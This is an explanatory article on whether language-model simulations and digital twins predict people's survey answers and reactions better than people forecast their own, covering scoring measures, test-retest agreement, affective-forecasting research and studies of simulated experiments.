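# Can language models predict human reactions better than people predict their own?

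## Reactions, forecasts and how predictions are scored

A large language model is a computer program that has learned, from a very large amount of text, to continue whatever text someone gives it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. In the early 2020s researchers began using these models to predict how people would respond to surveys and experiments. They usually describe a person to the model, add a survey question or the instructions of an experiment, and record its answer. Pollsters, market researchers and social scientists took an interest because a survey of real people costs money and takes weeks or months, while a model produces answers in minutes.

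People were predicting their own reactions long before language models existed. Anyone who accepts a job in another city or signs up for a marathon is guessing how they will feel later, and psychologists have spent decades documenting how such guesses go wrong. Language models can now try to predict the same reactions, which raises the question of whether they or people do it better.

A reaction is what a person answers, chooses, does or feels when a situation arises. A self-forecast is the person's own prediction of that reaction. A simulation is a language model's output when asked to respond as a person or group would. The description given to the model before the question is called a persona prompt, and it often contains only demographics, such as "a 52-year-old woman from Ohio with a college degree". A digital twin is a simulation of one real, identified person based on extensive data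 about them, such as a long interview or hundreds of earlier survey answers.

### Three questions that sound like one

"Can a model predict how people react?" could mean at least three things. A pollster wants to know a population's average answer, or how its answers spread over the options. Someone testing an intervention wants to know the treatment effect, which is the average difference in response between people who get the intervention and people who don't. Someone deciding whether to take a job in another city wants to know how one person, themselves, would react.

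A model can succeed at one of these and fail at the others. Suppose people who read a leaflet about vaccines rate their trust in vaccines at 3.5 out of 5 on average, and people who did not read it give 3.0. A model predicts 4.5 and 4.0. Both predictions are a full point too high, but the model correctly predicts that the leaflet raises trust by half a point. These predictions would be no use to a pollster trying to measure trust, but they might satisfy a health agency choosing between leaflets.

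Even accurate predictions of population averages and treatment effects don't, by themselves, show that a model can predict individuals' answers. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with a thought experiment in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* Suppose a set of simulated answers reproduces the human averages and the treatment effect perfectly. Shuffling those answers at random among the people in each group would leave the averages and the treatment effect unchanged, but the answer assigned to each person would no longer carry information about that person.

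Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, point out that a simulated population can match the human answers on every question and still consist of respondents who combine answers in ways no real person does.

These distinctions are easy to miss, partly because the results are all reported as percentages. *Position* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which argues that simulations are a promising research method, lists two of the best-known findings close together. In one, a model predicted 91% of the variation in average treatment effects, after an adjustment for measurement error. In the other, digital twins predicted people's survey answers 85% as well as people matched their own answers two weeks apart. Both are impressive, but 91 and 85 aren't on the same scale. The 91% concerns which experiments produce bigger effects, not individuals,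 while the 85% is a ratio between two rates of matching answers.

Only the question about one person's reaction bears directly on self-forecasts, because a self-forecast is about one person. Someone could still use the average reaction to moving house to predict each mover's reaction, and it might be a decent prediction. But it would then be a prediction about individuals, so the fair test is to compare it with each mover's reaction separately.

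### Answering twice is not forecasting

Most studies of digital twins compare the model with a human standard that is easy to mistake for a self-forecast. One such standard is test-retest agreement, which is how often people give the same answer when asked the same question again. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), 1,052 American adults answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and answered them again about two weeks later. The two sets of answers matched 79.5% of the time.

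Participants in that comparison answered the same questions in both rounds, without predicting their answers. To get a self-forecast, a researcher has to ask people what they will answer, choose or feel in a future situation, then record what happens when it arrives. For a settled opinion the difference may hardly matter, since people can sensibly predict that they will give the same answer they would give now. But someone predicting how they will react to a first child or a lost job has no earlier answer to repeat and has to imagine the situation, which introduces other kinds of error.

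So a digital twin that comes close to test-retest agreement matches people's answers almost as well as they match their own when asked again. Only a study that collects self-forecasts can show whether the twin predicts people's answers better than they do.

### Four ways to score a prediction

The simplest score is exact-match accuracy, the share of predictions that match the person's actual answer. It suits questions with unordered options, like which candidate someone voted for. It is rather harsh on rating scales, because if someone answered 7, predictions of 6 and 1 count as equally wrong.

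A gentler score gives credit for near misses. Take the average distance between prediction and answer, divide by the range of the scale, and subtract the result from one:

accuracy = 1 − (average error ÷ range)

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) uses this measure in a large test of digital twins. In its example, a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6. The error is 1 and the range is 6, so the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.833. On a yes-or-no question the two scores are the same, because the only possible error is the whole range. On longer scales they can differ, so two studies that both report "accuracy" may not be measuring the same thing.

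Correlation across people measures whether, for a given question, the people with higher predictions also give higher answers. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning that predictions and answers have no linear relationship. A researcher can also compute the correlation across questions for one person, but this tends to be much higher because nearly everyone agrees strongly with some statements and rejects others. A model can therefore do well by predicting which statements are popular, without any information about the person. Peng and colleagues caution that their correlations, which they computed across people, are not comparable with figures that others computed across questions.

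The remaining score is normalised accuracy, a model's accuracy divided by test-retest agreement. The arithmetic below shows that a model can match people better than they match themselves, contrary to the reasoning behind this score.

### Five people and three predictions

An example shows how much the choice of score matters. Five people answer a question on a scale from 1 to 5. Their answers are 3, 4, 4, 5 and 4, which average 4. Here are three sets of predictions for them.

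| Predictions | Exact matches | 1 − (average error ÷ range) | Correlation across people | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 60% | 0.90 | none | 4 |
| 2, 3, 3, 4, 3 | 0% | 0.75 | 1 | 3 |
| 4, 3, 4, 4, 5 | 20% | 0.80 | 0 | 4 |

The first row predicts 4 for everyone. It is off by one for two people and right for the other three, so the average error is 0.4. Dividing that by the range of 4 and subtracting the result from 1 gives an accuracy of 0.90. The accuracy is high even though the predictions would be the same for any five people and so don't track differences between them. The correlation is undefined because the predictions never vary, and Peng and colleagues count such cases as 0.

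In the second row, each prediction is one less than the person's true answer. Accuracy falls to 0.75, but the predictions still put people in the correct order and correlate perfectly with their answers.

The third row contains the right set of answers (one 3, three 4s and one 5), but they are matched to the wrong people, as in the shuffle from Wang and colleagues' thought experiment. The average and spread are correct, and the accuracy of 0.80 is higher than the second row's, but the row is useless for predicting who will give which answer.

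Which row is best depends on how the predictions will be used. The second row has the big advantage that its predictions can be corrected. Anyone who checks a few real answers will notice that they run a point low, and adding one makes them perfect. Wang and colleagues make the same observation about biased predictions that keep people in the right order. The first and third rows can't be corrected this way because they contain no information about individuals. But until someone makes the correction, the second row gives a wrong answer to every user who asks "how much will I like this?"

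This also happens with real data. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, Huang and Lee (2026) had three models predict people's views on vaccine safety, and the model with the highest agreement score also had the largest average error. Their agreement score, weighted kappa, compares the squared errors with those expected by chance, given the averages and spreads of the two sets of answers. For the five people above, it is about 0.44 for the second row and 0 for the other two, even though the second row has the largest average error.

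For this reason, a single number is rarely enough. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), a study of digital twins built from socio-economic data, reports accuracy, correlation, and the spread of the twins' answers divided by the spread of the human answers. A ratio below 1 indicates under-dispersion, which means the simulated answers vary less than the human ones. In the table, the first row has a ratio of 0, the lowest possible, and the other two have a ratio of 1.

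### What a predictor gets for free

We can't tell whether an accuracy of 0.75 is good without knowing what a predictor could score with no information about the person. Guessing at random among the five options for the five people above would score about 0.63 on average. Peng and colleagues found almost the same figure for random answers in their own data, 0.629, and a model with no information about the person reached 0.734. Their full digital twins scored 0.748, only 0.014 higher than that model.

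Chance is a low bar anyway. A better one is the commonest answer: find out what most people say and predict it for everybody. In Park and colleagues' survey data, random guessing was right 35% of the time and the commonest answer 59.3% of the time. (The commonest answer is the best single guess for exact matches. For average error the best single guess is the median. In the five-person example both are 4.)

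A stricter test compares a model with a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) built such a table in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, and they argue that individual accuracy can't be interpreted without baselines like this. The table was right 58.9% of the time on American social attitudes but only 38.8% of the time on a survey of values in 63 countries. A model with 50% accuracy would therefore trail the table by nine points on the first survey and lead it by eleven on the second.

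Normalised accuracy makes the problem worse because it raises every score. Park and colleagues got 59.3% accuracy by predicting the most common answer, and test-retest agreement in their sample was 79.5%. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 75%, so a predictor that gives every person the same answer can truthfully be described as "75% as accurate as people are with themselves." A predictor with 69.4% accuracy, halfway between 59.3% and 79.5%, would have a normalised accuracy of 87%. Both descriptions are correct, but "halfway" gives a better idea of how much information the predictor has about individuals.

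### Why test-retest agreement is not a ceiling

People match their own earlier answers only 79.5% of the time, but this test-retest agreement is not necessarily an upper limit on how accurately others can predict their answers.

Take someone who is a little unsure about a question and says yes with probability 0.8 each time they hear it, independently of what they said before. Two of their answers agree if both are yes or both are no:

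0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68

If a person answers yes 80% of the time, independently on each occasion, their test-retest agreement is 68%. A predictor that always predicts yes is right 80% of the time. Its normalised accuracy is 0.80 ÷ 0.68, or about 1.18, so test-retest agreement is not a ceiling on accuracy.

This is because a person's original and repeated answers both vary randomly. Each time, the person has a one in five chance of giving their less likely answer, and doing so on either occasion can make the two answers differ. The predictor adds no random variation to its guess.

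The same holds for any number of options. If a person picks the options with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, two independent answers agree with probability p₁² + p₂² + …. This sum can never exceed the largest of the probabilities, which is the true limit on exact-match accuracy. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, expresses the same limit as an error rate, with the lowest possible error equal to one minus the probability of the most likely answer.

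Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, used a simulation to show that a model can agree with annotators more than they agree with each other. Two artificial annotators sorted items into two classes with some randomness, and a simple statistical model learned from 1,000 of their labels. On new items, the annotators' agreement with each other scored 0.58 on F1, a common measure of classification that runs from 0 to 1, while the model's agreement with them scored 0.67. Both annotators followed the same rule, so the result also applies to one annotator labelling everything twice. Richie and colleagues explicitly extend their conclusion to this test-retest agreement.

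The true limit may still be hard to reach. Suppose half of a population leans towards yes with probability 0.8 and the other half leans towards no just as strongly. Always predicting yes is now right only 50% of the time. Test-retest agreement is still 68% and the limit is still 80%, but reaching it requires identifying which way each person leans.

The independence assumption also matters. If people remember their first answer and repeat it to be consistent, their answers can agree almost perfectly even when the first was close to a coin toss. Test-retest agreement is then higher than any predictor's accuracy could be. The probabilities are also hard to estimate. Inoshita had about three annotators' labels for each text in a set sorted into seven emotion classes, and the estimate of the lowest possible error ranged from about 26% to 39% depending on the statistical method. A test-retest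 study collects only two answers per person, which provide even less information about any one person's probabilities.

People forecasting their own answers can exceed their test-retest agreement in the same way a model can. Someone who knows they usually say yes, and always forecasts yes, will be right 80% of the time, even though their answers on two occasions match only 68% of the time.

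## How people forecast their own reactions

When people forecast their own reactions, they often forecast feelings, such as how happy they will be in a new job. Psychologists call this affective forecasting.

In many studies of how people forecast their own reactions, one group makes the forecasts and a different group experiences the event. These studies can therefore show whether forecasts are too high or too low on average, but not whether any individual's forecast was right.

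### From imagined event to forecast

*Affective Forecasting* (Wilson and Gilbert, 2003) describes how people forecast their feelings about an event in three steps, each of which can go wrong. They first imagine the event. They then work out how they feel about it by remembering how something similar felt, noticing their reaction to the thought of it, or relying on a general belief such as "weddings are joyful". Finally, they correct for anything peculiar to the present moment, such as being hungry or having a cold.

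People can mispredict their reactions because the event turns out differently from how they imagined it. Wilson and Gilbert give the example of a woman who imagines a trouble-free birth and a quiet hour with her baby, but has 24 hours of labour, a Caesarean and in-laws with video cameras. *Accuracy and Artifact* (Levine, Lench and colleagues, 2012) reports on a psychology class in which 60% of students expected an exam grade in the A range and 18% got one. A student who knew exactly how an A would feel could still mispredict their mood if they got a lower grade.

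People can also mispredict how an event will make them feel even when they know what will happen. In a 2001 experiment that Wilson and Gilbert recount, the psychologists Woodzicka and LaFrance described to women a job interview in which the interviewer asks three sexually harassing questions. The women predicted that they would feel mostly anger and little fear. Other women then went through such an interview, believing it was real. Their main reaction was fear, and relatively few reported anger.

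Comparing options also distorts people's forecasts, because it draws attention to whatever differs between them. Wilson, Gilbert and Elizabeth Dunn tested this at a university that assigns students to dormitories by lottery. First-year students predicted, on a scale from 1 to 7, how happy they would be overall if they were assigned to each dormitory. A year later, the researchers asked them how happy they were.

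| | Predicted happiness | Actual happiness |
|---|---|---|
| Undesirable houses | 3.43 | 5.37 |
| Desirable houses | 5.96 | 5.45 |

The students expected the lottery to make a difference of two and a half points in their happiness, but the actual difference was less than a tenth of a point. Their forecasts depended mostly on location and looks, which varied between houses, but their later happiness depended more on their social life, including roommates who would have moved with them to any house.

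These forecasts are less accurate than a single guess applied to everyone, with no information about the individual. The average error can't be smaller than the gap between average predicted and average actual happiness, so students in undesirable houses misjudged their own happiness by at least 1.9 points on average. Guessing 5.4 for all of them would have given an average error of about 1.2 at most, judging by the spread of their answers. Choosing 5.4 requires some idea of how happy students usually are, but a university could find that out with a short survey.

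People then work out how the event would feel, relying heavily on memory. They judge how painful a past colonoscopy was mainly by its worst moment and its end, and hardly at all by how long it lasted, so someone forecasting from memory may expect a 30-minute procedure to be no worse than a 20-minute one. General beliefs can also mislead people. Wilson and Gilbert cite a study in which many women believed and remembered that their moods were worse during their periods, although their daily ratings over several weeks showed no difference.

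Correcting for how they feel now takes people effort. In another experiment, hungry and well-fed people predicted how much they would enjoy spaghetti with meat sauce the next morning or the next evening. Hungry people expected to enjoy it more in the morning than well-fed people did, but still less than in the evening. When the researchers also kept their minds busy, hungry people expected to enjoy it as much in the morning as in the evening. They seem to have started from how good spaghetti sounded right then and adjusted for the time of day if they had the attention to spare.

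### The impact bias

Many of these mistakes could make people either overestimate or underestimate their reactions. The expectant mother, for example, might have dreaded the birth and had an easy one. But when researchers compare forecasts with actual feelings, they mostly find that people expect events to affect them more than they do. Wilson and Gilbert call this the impact bias and describe it as the most common forecasting error found in the field. Researchers have found it among sports fans, dieters, professors and people awaiting HIV test results.

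One of the more convincing demonstrations that people mispredict their feelings uses a staged dating game. College students competed against someone of the same sex for a hypothetical date, and the experimenters chose the winner at random. Other students, who only imagined losing, predicted they would feel worse than the losers actually felt. The researchers also offered everyone what they presented as a mood-enhancing herbal drug. Students who imagined losing chose a higher dose than students who had just lost, so differences in how people use rating scales don't fully explain the error.

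People often overestimate how strongly they will feel, partly because of focalism, the tendency to think about the event alone and forget everything else that will be going on. Levine and colleagues describe a study by Wilson and others in which college football fans overestimated how much a win or loss would affect their happiness and how much they would think about the game. When the fans wrote out how they would spend the following days (classes, meals, friends) before forecasting, their forecasts were less extreme but still inaccurate.

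People also overlook their own ability to cope. In a later article also called *Affective Forecasting*, Wilson and Gilbert (2005) argue that people recover faster by making sense of what happens to them, but don't anticipate this when they predict their feelings. The oversight is worst for bad events. For example, a person who expects a rejection to hurt for a year isn't considering that they will find explanations for it within months, which will make it hurt less.

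The term "impact bias" covers several mistakes. A fan who is less happy the day after a win than they predicted may have overestimated their initial joy, or predicted it correctly but misjudged how fast it would fade. A single measurement isn't enough to determine which mistake they made. Wilson and Gilbert thought the distinction didn't matter in most cases, while their critics thought it mattered a lot.

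### The dispute over what people were asked

Most studies ask people to imagine an event and then say how happy they will feel "in general" some time afterwards. Later the researchers ask them how happy they feel in general, without mentioning the event. Levine and colleagues suspected that people interpret these nearly identical questions differently. Having just imagined an election victory, people take the first question to be about the victory.

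To test this, the researchers asked 394 students with a preferred candidate in the 2008 presidential election how they would feel if Barack Obama won. They asked three weeks before the election, then asked how the students felt one to three days after it. When the later question was about happiness in general, both camps had forecast more extreme feelings than they reported. When it was about Obama's election, this bias disappeared. John McCain's supporters were as unhappy as they had predicted, and Obama's supporters were slightly happier than they had predicted. The correlation between forecasts and later feelings was 0.89 for the specific question and 0.30 for the general one.

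The 0.89 correlation is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it looks, because it pools the two camps, whose forecasts averaged about 7.5 and 3 on a nine-point scale. An outsider who knew only which candidate each student preferred would also have got a high correlation.

The evidence that people misread the general question is more direct. In a follow-up, Levine and colleagues asked 99 students how happy they would feel in general if their candidate won, then asked how they had understood the question. Depending on the wording of the options, 75% or 81% said they had taken it to be about the election. With the first wording, students who misread the question had forecast a happiness of 7.7 out of 9, compared with 7.0 for those who read it as intended. In the exam study, asking two clarifying questions first made forecasts more moderate, with students expecting to be at 5.1 instead of 4.3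 after a disappointing grade.

In *The impact bias is alive and well*, Wilson and Gilbert (2013) argued that the experimental results of Levine and colleagues had other explanations. They also objected that the group's meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, left out many studies that contradicted its claim, sorted studies by a faulty scheme, miscoded some, and lumped together conditions meant to produce opposite effects. The original analysis had found that, on average, people did not overestimate their feelings about an event when those feelings were measured straight away. After making corrections, Wilson and Gilbert put the average overestimation at half a standard deviation, or about a third if they dropped the most disputed studies.

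In *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013) defended their coding and objected that Wilson and Gilbert had recoded studies one at a time without a consistent rule. They also ran a new experiment to settle what counts as "straight away". Some people read a summary of an article about a child's death and predicted how bad they would feel after reading all of it. Others read the article and rated their feelings at different moments.

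| | How bad people felt (9-point scale) |
|---|---|
| Forecast | 4.92 |
| Immediately after reading | 4.33 |
| After two questions about the article's style | 3.41 |
| After a two-minute neutral video | 2.93 |

The difference between the forecast and the immediate reaction was not statistically significant, although it was in the direction Wilson and Gilbert would expect. The forecast was two points higher than how people felt two minutes later. Both sides can cite this result, because people came close to predicting their immediate reaction but did much worse at predicting how they would feel shortly afterwards.

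The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Levine and colleagues accept that when people forecast their feelings, they overlook other events and their own adaptation, and overestimate effects on their general mood. Question wording seems to enlarge the impact bias without creating all of it. Misreading the question can't easily explain why students who imagined losing a date wanted more of the drug. It might explain part of the housing result, since some students may have predicted how they would feel about the house rather than their general mood.

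Later work distinguished features of emotion that had been grouped under a single term. Lench, Levine and colleagues (2019), in *When and Why People Misestimate Future Feelings*, followed 643 students receiving exam grades and 706 Americans through the 2016 election. People predicted how intensely they would feel about the event more accurately than how often they would have those feelings or how the event would affect their mood. They overestimated the effect on their mood, and did so more as time passed.

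In Lench and colleagues' explanation of this pattern, how strongly people feel about an event depends on how important it is to them, which tends to stay the same between forecast and experience. How often they feel that way depends on how often they think about the event, which varies with whatever else happens that week.

Carlson, Levine and colleagues (2023) found the same order in *Using emotion to guide decisions*. They asked 178 medical students to predict their happiness on an evening in the week after Match Day, when graduates learn which hospital programme will train them. The students forecast intensity better than frequency or duration, and said they had relied more on expected intensity when ranking programmes. But Carlson and colleagues point out that overall life satisfaction is more closely related to how often people feel happy than to how intensely, so the aspect of happiness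 that people forecast best may matter less from day to day.

PsyPost's *Most voters overestimated the emotional impact of 2020 presidential results* reports on a study by Lench, which found that voters generally expected to have stronger feelings about the result than they did. The exception was Trump supporters with very negative beliefs about Joe Biden.

### Ranking feelings and gauging them

All of this concerns whether forecasts are too high or too low. In a 2012 meta-analysis, Mathieu and Gosling argued that this is only one kind of accuracy. Forecasts that all miss in the same direction can still rank people correctly, as in the five-person example.

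Judged this way, forecasts carry some information, but not much. Mathieu and Gosling, whom Levine and colleagues cite, found an average correlation of 0.28 between forecast and experienced emotion across 16 studies. The forecasts therefore accounted for about 8% (0.28 squared) of the differences between people in what they felt. That leaves plenty of room for another predictor to do better, although many of the studies may have used the ambiguous general question, which would lower the correlation.

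### When reactions last

The 2024 US presidential election provides a useful test of whether people always recover sooner than they expect, as research on the impact bias can suggest. *Psychological Forecasting in the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election* (2026) examined whether people can foresee how such an event will change their enduring traits as well as their feelings. This extended forecasting research to people's views of themselves and the world.

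Stavrova and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectories of Psychological Outcomes During the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election*, surveyed 623 Americans up to seven times, from three weeks before the vote to sixteen weeks after it. As the results came in, Democratic supporters reported lower well-being, optimism, sense of control over their lives and trust in institutions, and more cynicism. These changes lasted up to four months. Republican supporters changed in the opposite direction.

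The participants in that study didn't make forecasts, so we can't tell how accurate their forecasts would have been. But a Democrat who predicted in October that a defeat would still weigh on them in the new year may well have been right. Stavrova and colleagues also cite studies of elections in Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom that found no significant changes in winners' or losers' well-being. How long a reaction lasts depends on the event and the person, so telling everyone that they'll get over it faster than they expect would improve some forecasts and make others worse.

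### Forecasting what one will do

People can mispredict their actions as well as their feelings. Of the women who imagined the harassing job interview, 68% said they would refuse to answer at least one of the three questions, and 28% said they would confront the interviewer or leave. The women in the actual interview all answered every question, and none confronted the interviewer or left. Wilson and Gilbert trace this to the same error of imagination. Standing up to someone is much harder when one is frightened and confused than in an imagined scene where one feels angry and sure of oneself.

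People often fail to do what they intend to do, which psychologists call the intention-behaviour gap. This gap affects forecasts because people asked to predict their behaviour ("will you exercise next week?") tend to answer with what they plan to do. Webb and Sheeran's *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (2006) is a meta-analysis of 47 experiments that had succeeded in changing people's intentions. On average, the experiments strengthened intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and changed behaviour by 0.36. Changing intentions therefore does change behaviour, but by less. People can sincerely intend to do something and then forget, run out of time, or slip back into habits.

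Vanity may add to the error when people forecast their own good deeds. In *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"* (2000), Epley and Dunning asked Cornell University students about an upcoming charity daffodil sale. Some 83% predicted that they would buy at least one flower, and the students thought that 56% of their peers would, but 43% did. In another experiment, students said they would give away $2.44 of a $5 payment and guessed that others would give $1.83. The average gift was $1.53.

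The students overestimated everyone's generosity, but overestimated their own much more. Epley and Dunning argue that people consider what others usually do when predicting someone else's behavior, but set this aside when predicting their own. Someone who thinks "most students will walk past the stall, but I care about cancer research" has a good reason to expect to buy a daffodil, but most of the students who walk past have a similar reason.

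People can know at least as much about their own future behaviour as others do, even when their predictions about it are more biased. In *The Mixed Blessings of Self-Knowledge in Behavioral Prediction* (2006), Epley and Dunning found that people's predictions about themselves were more biased than their predictions about others, because they overestimated how often they would do desirable things such as voting. But their predictions about themselves also correlated more strongly with what happened, so they knew something about how they differed from one another.

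### What the person knows

The best evidence that people have private knowledge of their own feelings comes from *Highly accurate prediction of emotions surrounding the attacks of September 11, 2001* (Doré, Meksin and colleagues, 2016). The study analysed surveys that 202 American adults completed in 2001, 2002, 2004 and 2011. In each of the first three surveys, people rated their feelings about the attacks and predicted what those feelings would be around the time of the next survey.

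On a five-point scale, average forecasts of sadness, fear and anger were off by no more than 0.16 of a point, even over seven years. People also foresaw that their emotions would fade at different speeds. In September 2001 they felt about as much fear as anger, but they predicted that a year later their anger would exceed their fear by half a point, and the actual difference was 0.52. People who predicted one point more negative emotion than others for 2011 also reported more that year, by 0.84 of a point on average.

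People's forecasts helped to predict their later feelings even after Doré and colleagues took account of how they felt when they made the forecast and how they remembered feeling just after the attacks. So the forecasts added information that those other ratings didn't contain, rather than just repeating people's current feelings.

These conditions were favourable, however, because the attacks had already happened, so nobody had to imagine them, and the questions were about the attacks rather than mood in general. Only about a tenth of the 2,117 people who answered the first survey completed all four, and those who did may have cared unusually strongly about the subject.

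It is harder to say what the extra knowledge consists of, but the work of Lench and colleagues suggests that much of it is knowing how important something is. A woman whose father died in a hospital knows what working in one would mean to her, but a stranger who knew only her age, income and voting record would not. She also knows about plans and worries that she has never told anyone. If she shares what she knows, or her forecast of her own reaction, another predictor can use it as evidence.

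But people tend to leave a good deal of public knowledge out of their forecasts, such as how quickly others recovered from a similar event or how many others bought a daffodil. Someone else may therefore predict a person's reaction more accurately, even if that person has the most information about it.

### Which reactions people forecast well

People are most accurate at predicting whether something will feel good or bad. In the dating game, every forecaster expected to feel better after winning than after losing, and on average winners did feel better. People are also good at predicting which emotion they will feel if the event is simple. Wilson and Gilbert describe an experiment in which people who had read descriptions of pictures correctly expected to feel more fear at a snarling wolf than at kissing lovers, and more disgust at a filthy toilet than at the wolf.

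People are next best at predicting how strongly they will feel about a particular event, especially if it is familiar or has already happened. They are worse at predicting how often the feeling will return and what their general mood will be weeks later. Studies of feelings and studies of behaviour use different scales, so no one can place generosity or courage exactly in this order. But the largest errors here come from situations people had never faced and in which they hoped to behave well. In the harassment study, 68% of the women expected to refuse to answer a question, and none did.

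## Simulating a population's answers

A person's forecast of their own reaction covers one person, but researchers have mostly used language models to predict the reactions of whole populations. They simulate many hypothetical people and treat the answers as survey responses. Some call the result a silicon sample.

### From profiles to averages

Suppose a health agency wants to know whether a leaflet would raise Americans' trust in vaccines. A researcher first draws, say, 1,000 demographic profiles that together match the population's mix of ages, incomes, party loyalties and other traits. Copying whole profiles from real survey respondents is safest, because picking each trait separately produces unlikely combinations, such as 19-year-old widowers with doctorates.

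The researcher then writes each profile as a persona prompt, such as "You are a 34-year-old man in Texas. You finished high school and usually vote Republican." The survey question follows, with an instruction to reply with only a number from 1 to 5. The average answer estimates the population's trust. To simulate an experiment, the researcher also adds the leaflet to some of the prompts. The average answer with the leaflet minus the average without it estimates the treatment effect.

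An experiment with real people that compares two versions of a leaflet has to give them to different people, because someone who has read one version can't respond to the other as if they hadn't. In a simulation, the researcher can show the same persona both versions in separate sessions. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) simulated two experiments this way, so chance differences between two groups of personas couldn't distort the results.

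A subtler problem is that a short persona, with only four traits for example, leaves the model to fill in the rest of the person, and it may do so differently when the material changes. A leaflet about side effects might lead it to imagine a worried parent, when it would otherwise have imagined nobody in particular. Comparing answers with and without the leaflet would then mean comparing two different imagined people. Shao and colleagues guarded against this by building each persona from what a real participant had seen and answered before the experimental material appeared.

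### One answer or a probability for each

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. When the reply must be a number from 1 to 5, the researcher can record a single answer or, if the software allows, the probabilities of all five.

Suppose a persona's probabilities for the answers 1 to 5 are 5%, 15%, 30%, 40% and 10%. There are three ways to turn them into data:

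- Always take the most likely answer, which is 4. Researchers do this by setting the "temperature", which controls how random the model's choices are, to zero.
- Draw answers at random in proportion to the probabilities. The average of many draws will approach 3.35, but 100 draws will typically miss it by about 0.1.
- Read out the probabilities and calculate the average directly, which gives exactly 3.35.

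Taking the most likely answer makes a study easy to repeat, but it discards the model's uncertainty. A thousand personas with these probabilities would all answer 4, so their average would be too high and their answers wouldn't vary. It can also distort treatment effects. If the model gives 3 a probability of 36% and 4 a probability of 34%, and adding the leaflet moves three percentage points from 3 to 4, the average rises by only 0.03 but the most likely answer changes from 3 to 4. If 4 had already been slightly ahead, the most likely answer wouldn't have changed.

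Reading out probabilities avoids both the jumps and the noise of random draws, but it isn't always possible. Some companies don't reveal their models' probabilities. And when a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the probabilities depend on that reasoning, which varies from run to run, so the researcher still has to run the model several times.

### Seventy experiments

The best-known test of simulated experiments appeared in *Nature* in 2026. Ashokkumar, Hewitt, Ghezae and Willer gathered 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, all with plans registered in advance. The experiments had 119,330 participants and produced 469 effects. The team had GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, answer as representative samples of Americans would in each condition, then compared the answers across conditions as they would with real participants.

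The predicted effects correlated strongly with the actual ones. The correlation was calculated across effects rather than people, so a high value means that treatments with larger predicted effects also tended to have larger actual effects. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the study by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 on a slightly different set of effects. Shao and colleagues reanalysed the released predictions and found a correlation of 0.81 for the 156 comparisons about which the original researchers had stated a hypothesis.

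The *Nature* team also found that GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of humans. That is a fairly demanding standard, because pooling cancels out some individual errors. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, had already found something similar for one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts correlated with the results at 0.89, and the combined forecasts of 119 experts at 0.87. The correlation for GPT-3.5, the model before GPT-4, was only 0.07.

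In the *Nature* study, combining GPT-4's predictions with the human forecasts worked better than using either alone, which suggests that GPT-4 and the forecasters made somewhat different errors. But the forecasters were predicting strangers' average responses, not their own.

GPT-4's training text includes many research papers, so it might have remembered the experiments' results rather than predicted them. The team therefore looked separately at studies that nobody had published or posted publicly before the training data ended. The correlation for these studies stayed high, and was 0.90 in the earlier version. This doesn't mean GPT-4 did better on unfamiliar studies, because the two sets contained different experiments. The result makes it hard to attribute GPT-4's overall success to memory, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 could predict experiments unlike any it had read about. A new survey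 experiment on immigration, for example, may closely resemble dozens of old ones.

GPT-4's predictions correlated less strongly with the results in a second collection, made up of 15 megastudies with 606 effects, though the correlations were still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. A megastudy is one large experiment that tests many treatments against the same outcome, such as twenty messages meant to encourage vaccination. One plausible reason for the lower correlations is that a megastudy's treatments are harder to tell apart. A predictor can score well on 70 unrelated experiments by recognising which ones test strong treatments and which test weak ones. In a megastudy, experts have usually designed every treatment to work, so the predictor has to rank treatments that are all reasonably good.

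### Right order, wrong size

GPT-4 consistently overestimated the size of the effects. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes in a commentary on the *Nature* study that the predicted effects were around twice as big as the real ones.

Predictions can be twice as large as the actual effects and still correlate strongly with them. If four messages raise support for a policy by 1, 2, 3 and 6 points on a 100-point scale, and a model predicts exactly double each time, its predictions correlate perfectly with the results.

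| Message | Actual effect | Predicted effect | Error of the prediction | Error of predicting zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 6 | 12 | 6 | 6 |

The correlation between actual and predicted effects is 1, the highest possible. Correlation compares how far actual and predicted effects lie from their respective averages, relative to how spread out each set is. Doubling every prediction doubles both the distances and the spread, so the correlation doesn't change. It would still be 1 if the model predicted effects a hundred times too large.

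The last two columns are identical because a prediction of exactly double the true effect is off by the size of that effect, and so is a prediction that the message will have no effect. A model can therefore rank treatments perfectly and still estimate the size of their effects no better than if it had predicted zero for all of them.

GPT-4's actual predictions came close to this. Shao and colleagues found that the predictions reduced the average squared error by only 10% compared with predicting zero for every effect. When they shrank the predictions for each experiment by a factor estimated from the other experiments, the reduction rose to 66%. Most of the error in size therefore came from the predictions' overall scale, which is relatively easy to correct with dozens of similar experiments to learn from.

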